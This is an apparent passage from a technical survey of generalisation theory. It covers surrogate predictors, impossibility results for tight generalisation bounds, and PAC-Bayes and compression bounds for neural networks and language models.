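The largest gap between training and test error must shrink to zero on average as the problems and their samples grow together. If every problem is the same and $n_p=p$, this is the usual definition. Classes with VC dimension $d_p$ have the property for any distributions whenever $n_p$ grows faster than $d_p$. Because the property describes a limit, it gives no guarantee at a particular sample size.

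### Regression with the label noise removed

The first application is the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat w$ in linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. Negrea and colleagues prove that two-sided uniform convergence cannot show that it is consistent. Their bad dataset keeps the inputs and reverses the noise in every label, which leaves the distribution of the sample unchanged. The learned interpolator misses each label in this dataset by twice the noise. The later proof by Zhou and colleagues is similar but reverses the junk coordinates instead. Negrea and colleagues conclude that, even if we may discard up to a third of all samples, the expected largest gap stays above $1.5\sigma^2$ for arbitrarily large $n$.

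The surrogate $\hat w_0$ is the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with noise-free labels. It is the projection of the true weights $w^*$ onto the space spanned by the training inputs, so it is never longer than $w^*$, whereas the learned predictor $\hat w$ grows longer as it memorises more noise. In the junk-features example with 10,000 training examples, the squared length of $\hat w$ is about 101, and that of $\hat w_0$ is at most 1. This difference in length is why uniform convergence can work for the surrogates even though it fails for the learned predictors.

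The next table splits the expected test error in that example, where $\sigma^2=1$.

| Term | Value | Source of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Training error of the surrogate | 1.0000 | Average squared label noise |
| Extra test error of the learned predictor | 0.0011 | Direct analysis of the interpolator |
| Gap of the surrogate | 0.0001 | Uniform convergence |

The training error of the surrogate does not shrink as $n$ grows, because the prediction of $\hat w_0$ differs from each noisy label by exactly the noise in that label. Negrea and colleagues contrast this with standard covering arguments, which replace each predictor with a nearby one and make the difference as small as necessary. Here the difference tends to $\sigma^2$, the lowest test error any predictor can achieve, so it does not prevent a proof of consistency.

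If we scale the inputs so that their largest variance is 1 and write $V$ for their total variance, the final bound is

$$\mathbb E\,L(\hat w)\le\sigma^2+C\,\frac{\sigma^2+\|w^*\|^2\max(\sqrt V,\,V/\sqrt n)}{\sqrt n}+c\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac kn+\frac nR\Big)$$

for constants $C$ and $c$. Here $k$ is the number of high-variance directions and $R$ the effective rank of the others, as in the analysis of benign overfitting by Bartlett, Long and colleagues. The part from uniform convergence is loose. It comes to about $0.11\,C$ in the example, while the true gap of the surrogate is 0.0001.

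In the original version of the paper, Negrea and colleagues claimed that the surrogates have the structural property under slightly weaker conditions than those of Bartlett, Long and colleagues, and derived a new risk bound from this. Alexander Tsigler, a co-author of the benign overfitting paper, found an error in these results, caused by a missing hypothesis in a technical lemma. The corrected version assumes the same conditions as the benign overfitting paper and reaches essentially the same bound. The regression application is now a new way to organise the proof of a known result, with uniform convergence used in one step.

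### Forgetting part of the sample

Many problems have no label noise to remove, so Negrea and colleagues also give a general method. It keeps some of the information in the training set, redraws the rest from its distribution given what was kept, and trains on the new set. The surrogate is the random predictor this produces, and its error is averaged over the redraws. A redrawn training set has the same distribution as the original, so the surrogate has the same expected test error as $h_S$, and the first of the three terms is zero.

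The recipe is useful only if the surrogate keeps some, but not all, of the information about the sample. With all of it, the surrogate is $h_S$ and we still have the original problem. If the surrogate keeps none, it doesn't depend on the sample, and uniform convergence holds trivially because the class has one member. But the surrogate's expected training error then equals the expected test error of $h_S$, which is what we wanted to bound.

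Their example is a discrete version of the artificial learner that errs only on negated training points. The inputs are random strings of $b$ bits, where $b$ is even, and the label is 1 if at most half of the bits are ones. The learned classifier is right on every string except the exact opposites of the training strings, which it labels incorrectly unless they are also in the training set. It has zero training error and a test error of at most $n2^{-b}$. For the bad dataset, flip every bit of every training string and attach the correct labels. The usual argument then shows that the expected largest two-sided gap is at least

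$$1-\frac{n(n+1)}2\,2^{-b}.$$

The surrogate forgets the first $k$ bits of each training string. To misclassify the opposite of a training string, it now has to guess those $k$ bits correctly, so its expected error on the bad dataset falls from nearly 1 to at most $2^{-k}+(n-1)2^{-b}$. In return, its expected training error rises from zero to at most $(n-1)2^{-b}$. At most $(b-k)n$ bits of the sample still affect the surrogate, so the surrogate class is finite, and a union bound over it leads to

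$$\mathbb E[L(h_S)-L_S(h_S)]\le(n-1)2^{-b}+2\sqrt{\ln2\;n\,\big((b-k)n+1\big)}\;2^{-k}.$$

For 1,000 strings of 100 bits, the bound is about 0.94 if the surrogate forgets 14 bits per string, 0.014 if it forgets 20, and $10^{-8}$ if it forgets 40. In general, for $n$ strings of $b$ bits, the bound approaches zero only if the number of bits forgotten per string, $k$, exceeds $\log_2n+\tfrac12\log_2b$ by a growing margin. The required $k$ can be a small fraction of each string if $b$ is much larger than $\log_2n$, but in this example it totals thousands of bits over the whole sample.

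### The double-descent shape

In double descent, test error falls as models grow, rises to a peak near the size at which they can just fit the training data, then falls again. Negrea and colleagues obtain part of this shape by combining two bounds. The bound for short strings uses the VC dimension of the original class, which is at most $\min(n,2^{b-1})$ because a classifier can err on only one string in each pair of opposites. The bound for long strings uses the surrogate.

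The following values are for $n=1{,}000$. The VC column gives the square root of the VC dimension divided by $n$, without constants, and the last column uses a surrogate that discards half of each string. Each test error is the probability, calculated directly, that a new string is absent from the training set while its opposite is present.

| Bits per string | Test error | VC term | Surrogate bound |
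|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | almost 0 | 0.09 | above 1 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.36 | above 1 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.72 | above 1 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 1 | above 1 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 | above 1 |
| 30 | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 0.20 |
| 40 | $10^{-9}$ | 1 | 0.007 |

The smaller of the two bounds rises and then falls. There is no first descent because the classifier fits its training data at every size. The test error also peaks, at about 10 bits, where the training set contains a large share of all possible strings but still misses many. The bounds reproduce this peak only roughly, since both are still uninformative at 20 bits, where the test error has fallen to 0.1%.

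### What uniform convergence contributes

Negrea and colleagues say their method divides generalisation into a portion that uniform convergence explains and one that it does not. In the bit-string example, the first portion is close to zero. A surrogate that forgets $k$ bits errs on any given string with probability at most $n2^{-k}$. Its test error and its error on every possible sample therefore lie between 0 and $n2^{-k}$, and so does the gap between them. For $n=1{,}000$ and $k=20$ this gives 0.001, which is tighter than the 0.014 from the union bound and needs no statistical argument. The surrogate's training error depends on the probability that two random strings are opposites, and the same calculation bounds the test error of $h_S$ directly. Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that a direct bound was easy to find here. The example is better evidence of how little information separates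 a class with uniform convergence from one without it.

In regression, uniform convergence explains why the interpolator recovers the signal. For the more surprising fact that memorised noise does so little harm, the proof relies on the direct analysis by Bartlett, Long and colleagues. The linear classifier also splits into signal and noise parts, and the direct calculation for its noise weights already gives the whole test error.

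Zhou and colleagues' proof for low-norm interpolators also uses a surrogate, the interpolator with the lowest possible test error. This surrogate fits the noisy labels exactly, so it has no training error, and the uniform part of the argument covers the learned predictor itself. Uniform convergence therefore plays a larger part in their explanation, at least for the linear models where they can carry out the proof.

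### Later uses

Teng, Ma and Yuan (2021) take up the idea of treating signal and noise separately in *Towards Understanding Generalization via Decomposing Excess Risk Dynamics*. They compare ordinary training with two imaginary runs, one on noise-free labels and one on the label noise alone. In linear regression, the trained model's excess test error is at most twice the sum of the two runs' excess errors. They bound the excess error of the noise-free run using uniform convergence and that of the noise run using stability, which measures how much the output changes when one training example is replaced.

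When the signal is strong, this improves on applying stability to the whole training process, because a strong signal produces large early gradients, which make the stability bound poor. But the noise part of their bound is proportional to $t/n$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. They get a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ by stopping after roughly $\sqrt n$ steps. If training continues until the model interpolates, $t$ grows without limit and so does the bound, so it doesn't cover the case that Negrea and colleagues set out to explain.

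Other researchers create a surrogate by adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, which limits how much information the weights can carry about the training set. They then bound how much the noise changes the loss. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) surveys such comparisons for SGD.

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Dziugaite, Roy and colleagues (2022) found a limit to this approach in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*. They studied convex problems where the loss changes at a bounded rate and the weights stay in a bounded region. For these problems, a stability argument proves that suitably tuned gradient descent achieves the best possible worst-case rate, of order $1/\sqrt n$. The information-theoretic bounds they examined cannot recover that rate using a surrogate made by adding Gaussian noise to the weights,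 even if the noise level may depend on the data distribution. Enough noise to sufficiently reduce the information in the weights also damages the loss too much. The result shows that a surrogate can fail even when the original algorithm provably generalises, though it does not cover surrogates made by removing label noise or forgetting parts of the sample.

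## Limits of bounds computed from the trained model and its data

Many bounds, unlike surrogates, are meant to be computed after training. Their value depends on the learned model, and often on its training data, so it can differ between hypotheses. For example, a simple bound on the generalisation gap of a linear classifier with weights $w$ is $\|w\|/\sqrt n$. Such a bound could be small for the hypothesis that training returned even if it is large for a few others, whereas a single bound for the whole class must be large enough to cover them all.

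### A separate value for each hypothesis

Nagarajan and Kolter extend their argument to these bounds. As before, let $\mathcal S_\delta$ be a set of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$. The smallest value that a two-sided bound can give to the learned hypothesis $h_S$ is then

$$\sup_{T\in\mathcal S_\delta}|L(h_S)-L_T(h_S)|.$$

The hypothesis is now fixed, and only the sample $T$ varies. In the linear example, this value is at least $1-\varepsilon$ whenever the bad-dataset argument works for $S$. The argument fails with probability at most $11\delta/3$, as shown in the proof of the original theorem. The bound is therefore nearly vacuous on at least a fraction $1-11\delta/3$ of training sets, which is about 82% for $\delta=0.05$ and 8% for $\delta=1/4$. The original theorem needed only one hypothesis in the class to have a bad dataset, but here, for small $\delta$, nearly every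 hypothesis has one.

The extension still applies only to two-sided bounds that give a hypothesis the same value on every sample. A bound whose value also depends on the sample can be large for $h_S$ on $S'$, where the error is 1, and small on $S$, where the error is 0. An example is the inequality for Gaussian regression that tightens as the training error falls.

### Bounds that use only the learned model

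Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, also object that little can be learned about guarantees of good accuracy from the failure of two-sided bounds. They instead prove a negative result about upper bounds on test error. The result concerns the excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression with noisy labels, which is its test error minus the lowest achievable test error.

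They consider any function $\varepsilon(h,n,\delta)$ of the learned predictor, the number of examples and the confidence parameter, however it was derived. The function must satisfy two conditions. The first is that it is valid, meaning that for every distribution in a broad family, the excess error is at most $\varepsilon(h_S,n,\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The family contains all distributions whose inputs and labels have tails roughly no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 1.

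The function must also not get much worse too quickly with more data. For some constant $c$ and every predictor $h$,

$$\varepsilon(h,n_2,\delta)\le c\,\varepsilon(h,n_1,\delta)\qquad\text{whenever } n_2/2\le n_1\le n_2.$$

For the same predictor, doubling the sample size can therefore increase the bound by a factor of at most $c$. Any bound that falls as $n$ grows satisfies this condition with $c=1$, so it excludes very few bounds.

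For every such bound, Bartlett and Long construct a sequence of distributions with Gaussian inputs. For large $n$, the interpolator's excess error on these distributions is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Yet for most $n$, the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2. The exceptions make up at most a fraction of order $1/\ln(1/\delta)$ of the sample sizes from $s^2$ to $(s+1)^2-1$, for every large enough integer $s$.

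### Two distributions that lead to the same model

The proof uses two distributions that produce the same learned weights but very different test errors. For $n=10{,}000$, the construction starts from Gaussian inputs in 100 million dimensions, with variance 1/81 in one direction and a tiny variance in all the others. The labels are a linear function of the input plus noise of variance 1/81, and overfitting is benign for this distribution.

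We can build a new distribution $Q$ from 20,000 fixed inputs drawn from the original one. Each draw from $Q$ is one of these inputs, chosen uniformly at random, with a fresh noisy label. A sample of about 13,900 draws contains about 10,000 different inputs, of which about 6,900 occur exactly once. On each of those 6,900, the interpolator returns the recorded label, including its noise. When the same input is drawn again, its new label has independent noise, so the expected squared error is twice the noise variance. These inputs make up about 35% of $Q$, so the excess error is at least 35% of the noise variance.

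The learned weights do not show whether any inputs were repeated. If an input occurs several times with different labels, the least-squares fit passes through the average of those labels, so a shorter list containing each input once, with its average label, gives the same weights. That list has the same distribution as an ordinary sample of about 10,000 examples from a third distribution, $P$, in which inputs are Gaussian and each label is the average of a random number of noisy labels. Under $P$, a new input never coincides with a training input, and the excess error is only about 0.02% of the noise variance.

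A bound that is valid for $Q$ must usually be at least 35% of the noise variance for these weights. Since the bound uses no other information about the distribution, it must be about as large when the same weights come from $P$. The only remaining difference is the sample size, which is about 13,900 for $Q$ and 10,000 for $P$. Under the condition on $n$, the bound at 10,000 can be smaller than the bound at 13,900 by a factor of at most $c$. The number of different inputs in a sample from $Q$ also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 70. The argument therefore controls the bound over a range of sample sizes instead of at each one, which is why the theorem allows exceptions.

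### What properties of the distribution can add

The theorem doesn't apply to a bound proved only for Gaussian inputs, because such a bound need not be valid for $Q$, which is concentrated on 20,000 points. The tight bound of Koehler and colleagues is of this kind, and it also uses the average squared length of the inputs. The original analysis of benign overfitting uses more information about the inputs, namely their variance in every direction.

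Bartlett and Long suspected that the true variances are hard to learn from the data. When overfitting is benign, the sample variances are a very poor estimate of the true ones, because all but the few largest sample variances lie within a constant factor of each other. A tight bound may therefore require assumptions about the true variances.

The proof does not cover bounds that use the training set. In the example, about 3,100 inputs occur more than once in a sample from $Q$, and none do in a sample from $P$, so anyone who looks at the data can tell $P$ from $Q$. To rule out bounds that use both the model and the data, a proof needs two situations where the model looks the same in each, and so does the data.

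### Uniformly tight bounds

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, construct such situations. They call a bound tight if, with high probability, it is close to the actual test error, and uniformly tight if this holds for every combination of algorithm and distribution. They started from a 2020 study in which Jiang and colleagues examined more than a dozen published bounds and found none that met this standard.

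A uniformly tight bound amounts to an estimator, a formula that takes $S$ and $h_S$ and returns a number close to $L(h_S)$. If some member of the class makes no errors, a uniformly tight bound exists exactly when such an estimator does. Estimating $L(h_S)$ would be easy with held-out data, but the only data the formula may use is the training set.

They call a setting "overparameterised" if no algorithm can learn reliably from $n$ examples, regardless of the number of parameters. This means that every algorithm's test error stays above some level on a substantial share of the distributions considered. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and a training set of at most $d/2$ examples, they prove that no estimator is accurate to better than about 1/8 for all algorithms and distributions.

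To see why, suppose the class shatters 2,000 points, a coin flip sets the true label of each, and the training sample is 1,000 random draws from them with replacement. About 1,213 of the points never appear in the sample. One algorithm returns a fixed hypothesis whenever it fits the sample, and that hypothesis happens to match every true label, so the test error is zero. Another picks at random among the hypotheses that fit the sample, so it mislabels about half of the unseen points and has a test error of about 0.30.

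In both cases, the estimator's input is a random sample and a hypothesis that fits it but otherwise looks random. Nothing in this input distinguishes the cases, so the safest estimate is about 0.15, which is off by about 0.15 in either case. The theorem's 1/8 is slightly smaller because the proof uses only that $n$ examples leave at least $d-n$ points unseen.

Any estimator that works for the lucky algorithms must fail on roughly half of all pairs of a distribution and an algorithm that fits the data. But the argument relies on allowing any labels. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a set of natural images, half of which serve as training data, and make no assumption about how the images relate to their labels. In real datasets, images and labels are related. The theorem therefore helps explain why bounds proved without assumptions about the labels tend to be loose, but it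 doesn't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on photographs.

They argue that it covers many published bounds for large neural networks, including VC, Rademacher and spectral-norm bounds, but acknowledge that other researchers may disagree.

### When the bound may depend on the algorithm

Knowing the algorithm can be enough to get a tight bound. If an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the training error is a good estimate of the test error on every distribution. Gastpar and colleagues therefore ask which algorithms have a tight bound when the bound can use a full description of the algorithm as well as the training set.

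Their answer is a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how accurately its error can be estimated. Suppose that an algorithm does well when the truth lies in one part of a class, and that samples from this part look much like samples from the rest of the class. If the whole class is too rich to learn from $n$ examples, no estimator of this algorithm's error can be accurate on all distributions.

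In one of their examples, each input is a string of $d$ digits from 0 to 10, and its label is a weighted sum of the digits modulo 11, with unknown weights. No algorithm can determine all $d$ weights from $n$ examples if $n<d$. Suppose the algorithm uses only the first $n$ digits if it can fit the sample that way. It then has $n$ equations for $n$ unknown weights, and for about 90% of samples these have exactly one solution, whatever the labels are.

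If the true rule depends only on the first $n$ digits, the algorithm's solution is the true rule and its test error is zero. If the true rule also depends on another digit, the algorithm still fits every training example, but two different rules of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so its test error is 0.91. When the weights are random, the samples have the same distribution in both cases, so any estimate of the test error computed from the trained model and its data is off by at least 0.45 in one case.

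Gastpar and colleagues prove that when the true rule is chosen at random, every estimator is off by at least this much with probability above 0.4. Choosing between 0 and 0.91 by coin flip would be wrong half the time. The result also holds for any algorithm that is similarly biased towards some $n$-dimensional set of rules. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the label is the parity of some subset of the bits, the errors and probabilities are smaller.

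The example is artificial, but it has some relevance to neural networks. Even simple fully connected networks can represent parities, and some special architectures can learn suitable sets of them when trained with SGD.

Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to obtain tight bounds despite these results. One is to specify the distributions for which the bound is meant to be tight. The other is to assume something about the algorithm that prevents it from learning the kind of subclass on which the trade-off depends. They recommend stating one of these assumptions with every new bound for the overparameterised setting.

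### Which algorithms have tight bounds

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, relate the trade-off more directly to implicit bias. They say an algorithm interpolates with a set $F$ of hypotheses if it returns a member of $F$ whenever one fits the sample. Every class of large VC dimension $d$ contains a set $F$ such that interpolating with it rules out tight bounds when the number of training examples is at most $\sqrt d/10$. Any estimator of the algorithm's true error is then off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6, averaged over a suitable collection of distributions. With 1,000 examples, the result applies only if the VC dimension is at least 100 million. They prove a similar result for sets of functions that are nearly uncorrelated with one another, such as distinct parities.

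In the other direction, they show that a tight bound exists if the algorithm's loss changes little when we remove several training examples. We can then train on the remaining examples and test on the removed ones.

Gastpar and colleagues also use the conditional variance of the loss to characterise when tight bounds exist. Suppose we draw the distribution at random from a known collection. Given the sample, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average test error over the distributions that could have produced that sample. No estimator can have a mean squared error below the variance around this average. In the example with digits, the test error is 0 or 0.91 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.45. In November 2025 it was still unknown what happens when $n$ lies between $\sqrt d$ and $d$, and whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient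 for a tight bound.

### Classifiers that memorise exceptions

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer positive result for some classifiers that always have zero training error. The algorithms it covers train a simple base classifier and then memorise the correct label of every training example it gets wrong. The final classifier errs on a new input only if the base classifier gets it wrong and the input was not in the training data.

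One estimate of the test error is the fraction of training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and whose input occurs exactly once in the sample. It adapts the Good–Turing method, which estimates the probability that the next observation is new as the fraction of observations seen only once so far. If we removed such an example from the memorised list, the classifier would fall back on the base classifier and get it wrong. If the input occurred more than once, another copy would still supply the right label.

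The papaya predictor that memorises its sample has this structure. Its base classifier always predicts "not tasty", so if no two papayas have the same measurements, the estimate is the share of tasty papayas in the sample, which is close to the true test error of 1/2.

If the base classifier comes from a class of VC dimension $d$, the estimate has a mean squared error of order $d\ln(n/d)/n$ for every distribution and labelling. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem for small samples, because here the algorithm is known and the guarantee is useful only when $n$ is much larger than $d$. Some such condition is necessary, because Feldman and colleagues show that the estimate can fail even when the base classifier's training error reliably predicts its test error.

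They also give a simple quantity that no method can estimate reliably. Each observation is a row of $2^n+1$ bits. One unknown position always contains a 1, and all the others are fair coin flips. After $n$ observations, we select the position with the most ones and try to estimate its true frequency of ones. With probability about 37%, exactly one of the random positions has also shown only ones. If the special position was chosen at random, the selected position's true frequency is then equally likely to be 1 or 1/2, and we can't tell which from the data. No estimator can achieve a mean squared error below 1/64.

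### Why the negative results do not imply each other

In their 2023 preprint, Gastpar and colleagues described their theorems as more general and stronger than the two earlier negative results. In the version published in 2024, they still call them more general and stronger in important ways, but add that the results are "technically incomparable". They also write that both earlier results concern only bounds based on uniform convergence. This is true of the 2019 theorem, but Bartlett and Long's theorem covers any bound that is a function of the model, $n$ and $\delta$.

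The results differ in what stays fixed, what varies and what information the bound may use.

| Result | Fixed | Varies | Information available to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Distribution and algorithm | Sample on which a hypothesis is evaluated | Complete knowledge of the distribution and algorithm |
| Bartlett and Long | Algorithm (minimum-norm interpolation) | Distribution | Learned model, $n$ and $\delta$ |
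| Gastpar and colleagues, impossibility | Hypothesis class | Distribution and algorithm | Class, learned hypothesis and training set |
| Gastpar and colleagues, trade-off | Hypothesis class and algorithm | Distribution | Algorithm and training set |

A learner that ignores its data shows how most of these cases differ. Let $h_0$ be a labelling of 2,000 points chosen by coin flips, and let the learner return $h_0$ whatever the sample. Suppose $h_0$ happens to be correct and the training set has 1,000 examples.

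The learner can only return $h_0$, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided uniform convergence bound of about 0.04 for $\delta=0.05$, and the 2019 failure doesn't occur. But an error bound that uses only $h_0$, $n$ and $\delta$ must be 1 to hold for every distribution, because the learner would return $h_0$ even if every true label were the opposite of its prediction. Bartlett and Long prove this kind of failure for a far more interesting algorithm.

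A bound that depends on the sample but not the algorithm can't distinguish this learner from one that picks a fitting hypothesis at random, so for most choices of $h_0$ it can't be tight for both. A tight bound is possible once the algorithm is known, because for every distribution the training error is within about 0.04 of the test error with probability 95%.

For the learner that errs only on the negatives of its training inputs, every two-sided bound equals 1. But its training error reliably estimates its test error for any continuous distribution of inputs, regardless of how the labels are generated.

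The algorithm in the modulo-11 example shows the reverse. For a fixed truth that depends only on the first $n$ digits, the algorithm finds that truth on about 90% of samples. With $\delta=0.1$, we can therefore discard the other samples and keep a class with a single, perfect hypothesis, so the tightest two-sided bound is zero. But when the truth might also depend on another digit, no estimator can determine from the training set whether the algorithm has succeeded.

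## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The smallest bounds that researchers have proved for large neural networks vary from one hypothesis to another. They start from a weighted class, in which each hypothesis $h$ has a prior weight $P(h)$. The weights sum to at most 1 and cannot depend on the training data.

### From weights to description lengths

For a fixed hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than $t$ to $e^{-2nt^2}$. The finite-class bound allows every hypothesis the same probability of failure. A weighted class instead allows hypothesis $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$, which gives each hypothesis its own margin of error $t(h)$:

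$$e^{-2n\,t(h)^2}=\delta P(h).$$

The failure probabilities sum to at most $\delta$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$L(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

With equal prior weights, the bound reduces to the one-sided version of the finite-class bound. It is valid for any prior, as Wilson (2025) stresses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, and a poor choice of prior only makes it loose.

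The weights can come from a code that describes each hypothesis by a string of bits. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the weights $P(h)=2^{-\ell(h)}$ sum to at most 1, where $\ell(h)$ is the length of the codeword for $h$. The term $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $\ell(h)\ln2$, so a model with a short description gets a small bound. In Wilson's preferred code, the description is the shortest computer program that outputs the model, and its length is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute this length in general, but the size of the stored model file is an upper limit, apart from a small correction.

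For a model with zero training error on MNIST ($n=60{,}000$), ignoring the confidence term, a guarantee of at most 50% error requires

$$\ell\le\frac{2n\times0.5^2}{\ln2}\approx43{,}000\text{ bits}.$$

This is about 5.4 kilobytes, or one bit for every 23 weights in a network with a million weights. Using the same weights $P(h)$ on classifiers in the earlier argument for zero-error classifiers gives the bound $\ln(1/(\delta P(h)))/n$, which is smaller for short descriptions.

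| Description length (bits) | General bound | Bound for zero training error only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 43,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32,000,000 | 13.6 | 370 |

The last row is the million-weight network with 32 bits per weight.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to predictors that choose a hypothesis at random from a distribution $Q$ each time they make a prediction. Write $L(Q)$ and $L_S(Q)$ for the test and training error averaged over $Q$. In the version that Nagarajan and Kolter use, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every distribution $Q$ satisfies

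$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\le\eta,\qquad \eta=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The left-hand side measures how far apart the two error rates are, using

$$\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over hypotheses $h$ drawn from $Q$. The prior $P$ must not depend on the training data, but the posterior $Q$ may depend on them in any way and need not come from Bayes' rule.

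If $Q$ puts all its mass on a single hypothesis $h$, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is $\ln(1/P(h))$, as in the weighted class. Spreading $Q$ over many hypotheses can make this divergence much smaller. For example, if $Q$ and $P$ are Gaussian distributions with variance $s^2$ in every direction, centred on weights $w$ and $w_0$, the divergence is $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2s^2)$. A network whose weights tolerate more noise allows a larger $s$ and therefore gets a smaller bound. Neyshabur and colleagues used this fact to derive their spectral-norm bound.

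In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example with 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, randomisation can give a much better bound if we know the data distribution. We can then choose a prior that fixes the signal weights at their learned value and draws the noise weights from the Gaussian distribution that training produces. Using this prior as the posterior too makes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ zero and gives a guaranteed test error of about 1%. However, this randomised predictor contains none of the noise from the training set, and its outputs on the training examples are about 4, compared with 36 for the learned classifier.

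### Bounds for image classifiers

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy published the first well-known non-vacuous bound for an overparameterised neural network. They searched for a posterior that made the PAC-Bayes bound small, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes. Their bound covers a randomised three-layer network for MNIST. It was vacuous for networks trained on noisy labels.

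In 2018 Wenda Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used standard methods to compress a MobileNet trained on ImageNet, then obtained a non-vacuous bound for the compressed network.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) obtained a much smaller bound on CIFAR-10, guaranteeing with at least 95% probability that a model with millions of parameters has a test error of at most 16.6%. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), they restricted the weights to a low-dimensional subspace and then quantised them (rounded them to a small set of values). The guarantee again covers the compressed model. To reach 16.6%, a model with no errors on the 50,000 training images would need a description no longer than about 4,000 bits with the general formula, or 12,000 bits with the zero-error formula.

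### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word fragment or a character. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so researchers bound it by mixing a small uniform probability into the model's predictions, a technique called prediction smoothing. The tokens in a text are also not independent of one another.

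Lotfi and colleagues proved the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024 by treating each document as one example. They compressed the models with SubLoRA, which combines a low-dimensional subspace with low-rank changes to the weight matrices. In a second paper that year, they used a theorem for dependent sequences to treat each token as an example instead, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2.

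Finzi, Kapoor, Kolter and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, and quantised the weights to 4 bits each. Wilson does not call the token-level results compression bounds, because he reserves that term for models compressed into a lower-dimensional space. These results still apply to a quantised model with smoothed predictions, not the original network.

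The size of a quantised model doesn't depend on what it has learned. A billion weights at 4 bits each take four billion bits, even if the model has trained on only a few sentences. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) encode the training process instead of the final weights. A teacher model learns from real text. At each step, a student model with the same architecture generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. An algorithm picks one in such a way that the picked batch has the same distribution as text written by the teacher, and the student then trains on it.

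The code records only the index of each chosen batch. Anyone who has these indices, the student's initial weights and the random seed can repeat the training and recover the student without the teacher. Each index takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student at that step, so it is short when the two models make similar predictions.

Let $C$ be the length of the whole code, multiplied by $\ln2$ and divided by the number of training tokens. Ignoring a small confidence term, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

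$$C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens and $\Sigma$ is a non-negative term that reflects how much the loss varies.

Qiu and colleagues evaluated this bound on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with single characters as tokens. There were 96 possible characters, so uniform guessing has a loss of 4.56 nats (units of natural logarithm) per character. With two billion training characters, the bound on the test loss fell from 1.51 nats for a model with 1.7 million weights to 1.38 for one with 247 million. When they trained the larger model on 20 characters per weight, the guaranteed gap was 0.26 nats. The formula implies that the code then takes less than half a bit per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the guaranteed gap would be at least 1.16 nats, even if quantisation did not increase the loss.

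In training runs with 20 tokens per weight, the bound became tighter as models and datasets grew together. Nagarajan and Kolter had found that the norm-based bounds lacked this behaviour, although Qiu and colleagues don't show that their bound shrinks at the same rate as the true gap. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass through the data. Training loss kept falling after that, but the code grew faster than the loss fell.

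This guarantee covers the student with smoothed predictions, not the teacher. Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of the code without writing it, because the encoding time grows exponentially with the divergence between the models. The underlying theorem averages over the tokens that could have followed each passage in the training text, so applying it to new documents requires an additional assumption.

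Researchers now use similar methods for narrower tasks. For example, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies compression guarantees to language models that act as judges.

### From a randomised network to a single one

Nagarajan and Kolter examined the two usual ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into a bound for a single network $h$. Both use a distribution $Q_h$ for each network, typically centred on its weights.

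One method adds the differences between $h$ and the randomised network:

$$L(h)-L_S(h)\le\sqrt{2\eta}+2\eta+|L(h)-L(Q_h)|+|L_S(h)-L_S(Q_h)|.$$

Although the PAC-Bayes inequality is one-sided, its right-hand side also limits the gap in the other direction. The linear classifier gets every example in its bad dataset $S'$ wrong. If the randomised version gets these examples right, the last term is close to 1 when evaluated on $S'$. If it gets them wrong but does well on new data, its two error rates are far apart, and $\eta$ must be large because the inequality must also hold on $S'$, which is a typical sample.

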